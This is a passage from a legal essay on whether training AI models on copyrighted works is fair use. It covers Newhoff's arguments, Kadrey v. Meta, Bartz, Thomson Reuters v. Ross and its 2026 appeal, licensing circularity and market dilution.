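Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey had made a more careful version of the argument in *Fair Learning* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. A person can learn a work's unprotected facts and ideas by reading it, but a computer has to copy the whole work first. Lemley and Casey argued that such copying should usually be fair when the developer wants only the unprotected material. A company developing a self-driving car, for instance, copies photographs of stop signs to teach the car to recognise the signs, and has no interest in the photographer's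 composition. They thought the question was much harder when a system learns expression itself, for example to make songs in a particular singer's style. Their argument therefore supports Suno and Udio much less than it supports the car company.

Newhoff says little about the comparison. In the Illusion of More's *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk*, he objects to the AI industry's "self-serving, often anthropomorphizing, rhetoric". He also recalls the case of a monkey that photographed itself, which failed because animals have no copyright that a US court can enforce. His earlier complaint about giving rights to non-humans is similar. These remarks suggest that the law tolerates learning for people's sake, but Newhoff doesn't develop the point into an answer to Alsup.

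Others have done so. Charlesworth denies that AI systems learn at all, despite the human terms people use to describe them. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* collects several more objections, including the Copyright Office's. The Office says people retain only "imperfect impressions" of what they read, while training involves "perfect copies". It adds that a student could not rely on fair use to copy every book in the library.

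Alsup had partly allowed for this. He accepted that readers may have to pay for a book, and he ruled against Anthropic over the books it had pirated. But a student who buys a textbook has no general right to make more copies of it, and Anthropic copied its books many times during training. The comparison with reading can't justify those copies, because reading doesn't require any. At most it shows that a model's developer may use the ideas and techniques the model picks up. Developers need a separate justification for the copying, so Sag's argument is more useful to them than the comparison with schoolchildren.

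The remaining objections concern speed and scale. In *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines* (2024), Robert Brauneis argues that copyright's exclusive rights take human limitations for granted and that AI training "transcends" those limitations. Someone who reads every Agatha Christie novel needs months, forgets much of what she read and may never write a mystery herself. Authors could tolerate such readers without a right to control reading. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive quoted by the Copyright Alliance, argues that creators published their work expecting other people to learn from it but never agreed to machines that could compete with them at scale. That may be a good reason for Congress to act, but fair use doesn't depend on what authors expected, and few of them expected Google to scan their books.

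Judge Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. This is a strong objection to Alsup's treatment of market harm, but it doesn't show that training and publishing have the same purpose. The Alliance also quotes Chhabria's remark that an AI system's repeated processing of text "is not how a human reads a book", but he was explaining why Meta's use was transformative. The less training resembles reading, the more easily a developer can argue that training has a different purpose from the books.

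## Whether training harms the market: licence fees and competing works

Newhoff relies on two kinds of market harm, lost licence fees and competition from AI-generated works. Judge Chhabria considered both in *Kadrey*, in which Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. They argued mainly that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, and Chhabria held that this loss did not count. He thought they could have won by showing that AI-generated books would flood the market, but they offered no evidence of it. Although he ruled for Meta, he wrote that developers will often lose such cases because of the harm they do to the market for the works they copy.

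### Lost licence fees

In his 2024 post about Udio on The Illusion of More, Newhoff called the company's failure to license the recordings it copied "itself a potential market harm". When a company takes recordings without paying, the label loses any fee it could have charged for their use.

The usual objection is licensing circularity, which is that a lost fee counts as harm only if one already assumes the use needed a licence. If a newspaper critic quotes six sentences from a crime novel, the publisher could announce a price of $50 a sentence and tell the court it had lost $300. But the critic owes that money only if the review needed a licence, which is the question the court has to decide. If judges counted such losses, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case, because nobody who relies on fair use has paid for a licence.

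Courts do count some lost licence fees as market harm. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles for their files, although a clearing house already sold permission to make such copies. The Second Circuit counted the unpaid fees. But it also found the copying was not transformative, because the scientists used the copies much as they would have used the journals.

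Chhabria thought training was more like the critic's review. He relied on *Tresona Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a school choir's use of parts of popular songs was fair. The court observed that an owner always loses a potential market if one defines that market as licensing the disputed use. Chhabria concluded that authors cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use, and he had already found Meta's use transformative. Judge Alsup also refused to count lost training fees in *Bartz*.

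Newhoff replied on The Illusion of More by quoting the next part of *Tresona*, where the court explains that an owner can't keep others out of a fair use market merely by "developing or licensing a market" for parody, news reporting or other transformative uses. Newhoff takes this to mean that lost fees are irrelevant only if the use is transformative, and he thinks Chhabria and Alsup found training transformative without proper analysis. He is right that the first question depends on the second, so if a higher court decides that training is not transformative, Chhabria's reason for ignoring the fees no longer holds.

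Newhoff also quotes Keith Kupferschmid, the chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, who argues that circularity is a problem only when a market is speculative, and that AI developers already buy licences. But the passage Newhoff quotes from *Tresona* counts against this. If a copyright owner can't block a transformative use by licensing it, the existence of licences doesn't settle whether lost fees count as market harm. For example, if ten newspapers agree to pay a publisher for quotations, that doesn't oblige another newspaper to pay. Kupferschmid told Newhoff by email that *Warhol* casts doubt on cases like *Tresona*, though the Supreme Court decided only the first fair use factor in *Warhol*.

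Kupferschmid is right that developers pay for some training material. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, in cash and credits. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Both deals also let the AI company show users the publisher's journalism, so the price of training alone is not clear from these figures.

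In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence letting an AI company train its models on selected nonfiction, with the same amount going to the publisher. At $5,000 a book, licensing seven million books, roughly the number of pirated copies Anthropic downloaded, would cost $35 billion. A developer could negotiate a lower price or use fewer books, but a licensing market that is practical for one publisher's nonfiction may not be practical for every book in a library.

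The Copyright Office allowed for this difference in its May 2025 report on training. It thought that unlicensed copying should weigh against developers who can obtain licences, but that there is no functioning market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

In the Ross case, judges did count harm to a market for training data. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with several passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant" to train the program to recognise a good answer. The contractor based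 many of the questions on headnotes, Westlaw's case summaries.

Judge Bibas decided in 2023 that a jury should hear the fair use defence, but in February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters. On the first factor, he found that Ross had copied the headnotes commercially to build a legal research tool that would compete with Westlaw. The second and third factors favoured Ross. The fourth favoured Thomson Reuters because, as Ballard Spahr (2025) reported, Bibas found harm both to the existing market for legal research and to a potential market for AI training data. It did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its own data for training, because Ross had to prove that no such market existed or would suffer.

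In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticised the ruling on the purpose of Ross's use. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, much as nobody read the essays stored by the plagiarism checker. Sag thought Bibas came closest to explaining why the two cases ended differently when he observed that Ross, like Westlaw, found relevant opinions for its users.

Newhoff concluded on The Illusion of More that developers of generative AI have a weaker fair use defence than Ross, because he expected them to lose the second and third factors, which Ross had won. He acknowledged that they could cite Bibas's remark that Ross's AI was not generative, but replied that several plaintiffs had evidence of models "spitting back" their works. Four months later, Chhabria found for Meta on the third factor, contrary to part of Newhoff's prediction.

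The Third Circuit upheld Bibas's decision on 29 September 2026, in the first federal appeals ruling on fair use and AI training. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose". Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

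Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in the training process. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court accepted this was arguably a slight difference, but called the use "minimally transformative at best". The judges focused on the purpose of the finished product rather than on the training.

The court also distinguished the cases that AI developers rely on most, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Google's search tool could lead readers to buy a book, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to stop using Westlaw. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to make its games work, but Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions. Using the headnotes was easier, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". It also disagreed with Bibas on the third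 factor, because Ross had taken more than it needed and each headnote was a complete work.

The table shows which side each factor favoured in *Kadrey* and in the two Ross rulings.

| Factor | Ross, trial court (February 2025) | Kadrey v. Meta (June 2025) | Ross, appeals court (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Thomson Reuters | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Authors | Ross, slightly |
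| Amount copied | Ross | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Fair use? | No | Yes | No |

The appeals court's holding on licensing is less clear. Brinsa attributes the court's finding on market harm to Ross's plan to replace Westlaw. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court as finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing", and concludes that even an emerging market can count against a developer. The article is not reliable, because its headline presents one consideration as a general rule and Mills wrongly states that the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Bartz*.

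Even if the quotation is accurate, it doesn't contradict *Kadrey*. Chhabria excluded lost fees for transformative uses, and the Third Circuit found that Ross's use was barely transformative, if at all. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), filed by fifteen law professors in support of Thomson Reuters, had argued that counting lost licences as market harm was not circular. Their argument was good on the facts of the Ross case, but it doesn't follow that the authors who sued Meta should have won on the same ground.

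The court took care to distinguish Ross from generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's program "would not create any new expression" and only returned passages that judges had already written. Copyright lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test her reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Within ten days of the decision, the Copyright Alliance published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the opposing view and criticises the court for doing "a disservice to fair use".

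The decision supports Newhoff's method of asking what a product is for. A court applying it to Udio would compare Udio's songs with the recordings it copied, as Newhoff does. The method helps him less against a chatbot that writes computer code, translates letters and only sometimes produces a novel. Developers will also argue that they need large collections of creative works, whereas Ross could have written its own questions.

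### Competition from works that copy nothing

Ross competed with one identifiable product, whereas a model that generates stories competes with thousands of authors at once, usually without copying a protected passage from any of them. In a post about the Sony video recorder on The Illusion of More, Newhoff acknowledged that it was "plausible—even reasonable" to expect most output not to infringe. He called this one of the pitfalls of hoping that copyright can deal with the threat from AI output, because the law allows many similar works to exist side by side.

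Sag and two other law professors, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, argued that such competition is lawful. They were responding to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law and had suggested in late 2023 that training might be an unfair practice if it reduced the value of a creator's work. They replied that competition always reduces what producers can expect to earn, whether they make novels and paintings or cars and groceries.

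Newhoff objected to the comparison with groceries. He wrote that publishers may compete, but authors do not compete the way technology companies do, because no novelist wants every reader's undivided attention. He argued that artists need one another and all benefit from a diverse market. He also pointed to the lawsuits by the New York Times against OpenAI and by music publishers against Anthropic, in which the plaintiffs had evidence of output closely resembling their works.

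Newhoff's point about diversity is partly true, since a reader who enjoys one detective novel may buy another. But two novelists who submit manuscripts to the same publisher may be competing for one place on its list. The point also makes market harm harder to prove, because if new books generally help existing authors, he has to explain why AI-generated books would hurt them. The more convincing explanation is scale, because a person with a model can produce far more books than any novelist, at almost no cost.

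### Market dilution

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office warned that the speed and volume of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". A publisher of romance novels might sell fewer books because readers had thousands of generated romances to choose from, even if none of them copied its plots or sentences. Market dilution of this kind differs from ordinary market substitution because no particular generated book needs to replace a particular original.

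The Office quoted Newhoff in support of this idea, but his comment went further. He wrote that generative AI, if it doesn't produce market substitutes, "primarily represents potential harm to authors and future authorship". The fourth factor, however, concerns the market for "the copyrighted work". If a novelist gives up writing, the public may suffer a serious loss, but her decision does not by itself reduce the value of the books she has already published. Newhoff admits that the AI industry's objection to dilution "has some merit under traditional fair use analysis", and asks courts to adopt a broader test.

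Chhabria gave this argument its strongest judicial support. He wrote that training on copyrighted books will often "dramatically undermine" the market for those books and people's incentive to write. He expected the effect to vary. AI-generated mysteries would probably do little harm to Agatha Christie's sales, but they might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed or earning enough to keep writing. Newhoff welcomed this reasoning on The Illusion of More, although he disliked the judge's description of human writing as "old-fashioned" because readers might take it to mean outdated.

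The authors still lost because they had hardly argued dilution. They concentrated on licence fees and on Llama's ability to repeat fragments of their books, and Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". Llama could reproduce no more than about 50 words of any of the books, even when Meta's expert tried to extract them. The authors presented no evidence that Llama's output had reduced their sales or was likely to, while Meta had an expert analysis that found no such effect. Chhabria emphasised that he had ruled only that these authors made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful in general.

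Chhabria treated the evidence differently from Bibas. Bibas held the lack of market evidence against Ross, but Meta had produced some evidence, so the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* needed to answer it. An author who wants to use Chhabria's theory will need figures, such as sales in a genre before and after a surge of AI-generated titles. These would be more useful than general complaints about "slop", Newhoff's word for the worthless material he sees filling Amazon and Spotify. A book that nobody buys reduces another author's sales only if it makes that author's book harder to find.

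Even a clear fall in sales might not be enough to show market harm. Lee objects to treating competition from non-infringing works as a harm under copyright law, and so does Techdirt in its critique of the Copyright Office. Alsup also rejected the idea in his comparison to schoolchildren. No novelist owns the market for romance, and a model trained only on licensed or very old books could also flood that market. A court would therefore need to separate harm caused by AI in general from harm caused by copying the plaintiffs' books. That should be easier if those books made the model noticeably better at writing competing works.

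### Competing works and a different purpose

Newhoff finds a tension in *Kadrey* between the first factor and the fourth. Chhabria held that Meta's use had a different purpose from the books, but also thought the resulting works could compete with them. Newhoff argues that if people read both to be entertained and informed, "these are not different purposes".

The two findings are compatible to some extent. A use can be transformative and still harm the market, which is why judges weigh both factors. Chhabria treated Llama as a tool for many tasks, such as editing an email or writing code, and such a tool may also produce romances that hurt romance writers. In *Sega*, too, the Ninth Circuit allowed copying that led to competing games.

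But Newhoff's objection is stronger for more specialised products. If a company trains a model on songs and sells it to people who want songs, a court has little reason to describe the purpose as general text or sound processing. The Third Circuit's ruling gives Newhoff new support because it judged Ross's training by the service Ross meant to sell. No appeals court has yet applied that reasoning to generative AI, and the lawsuits against its developers were still under way when Mills wrote in October 2026.
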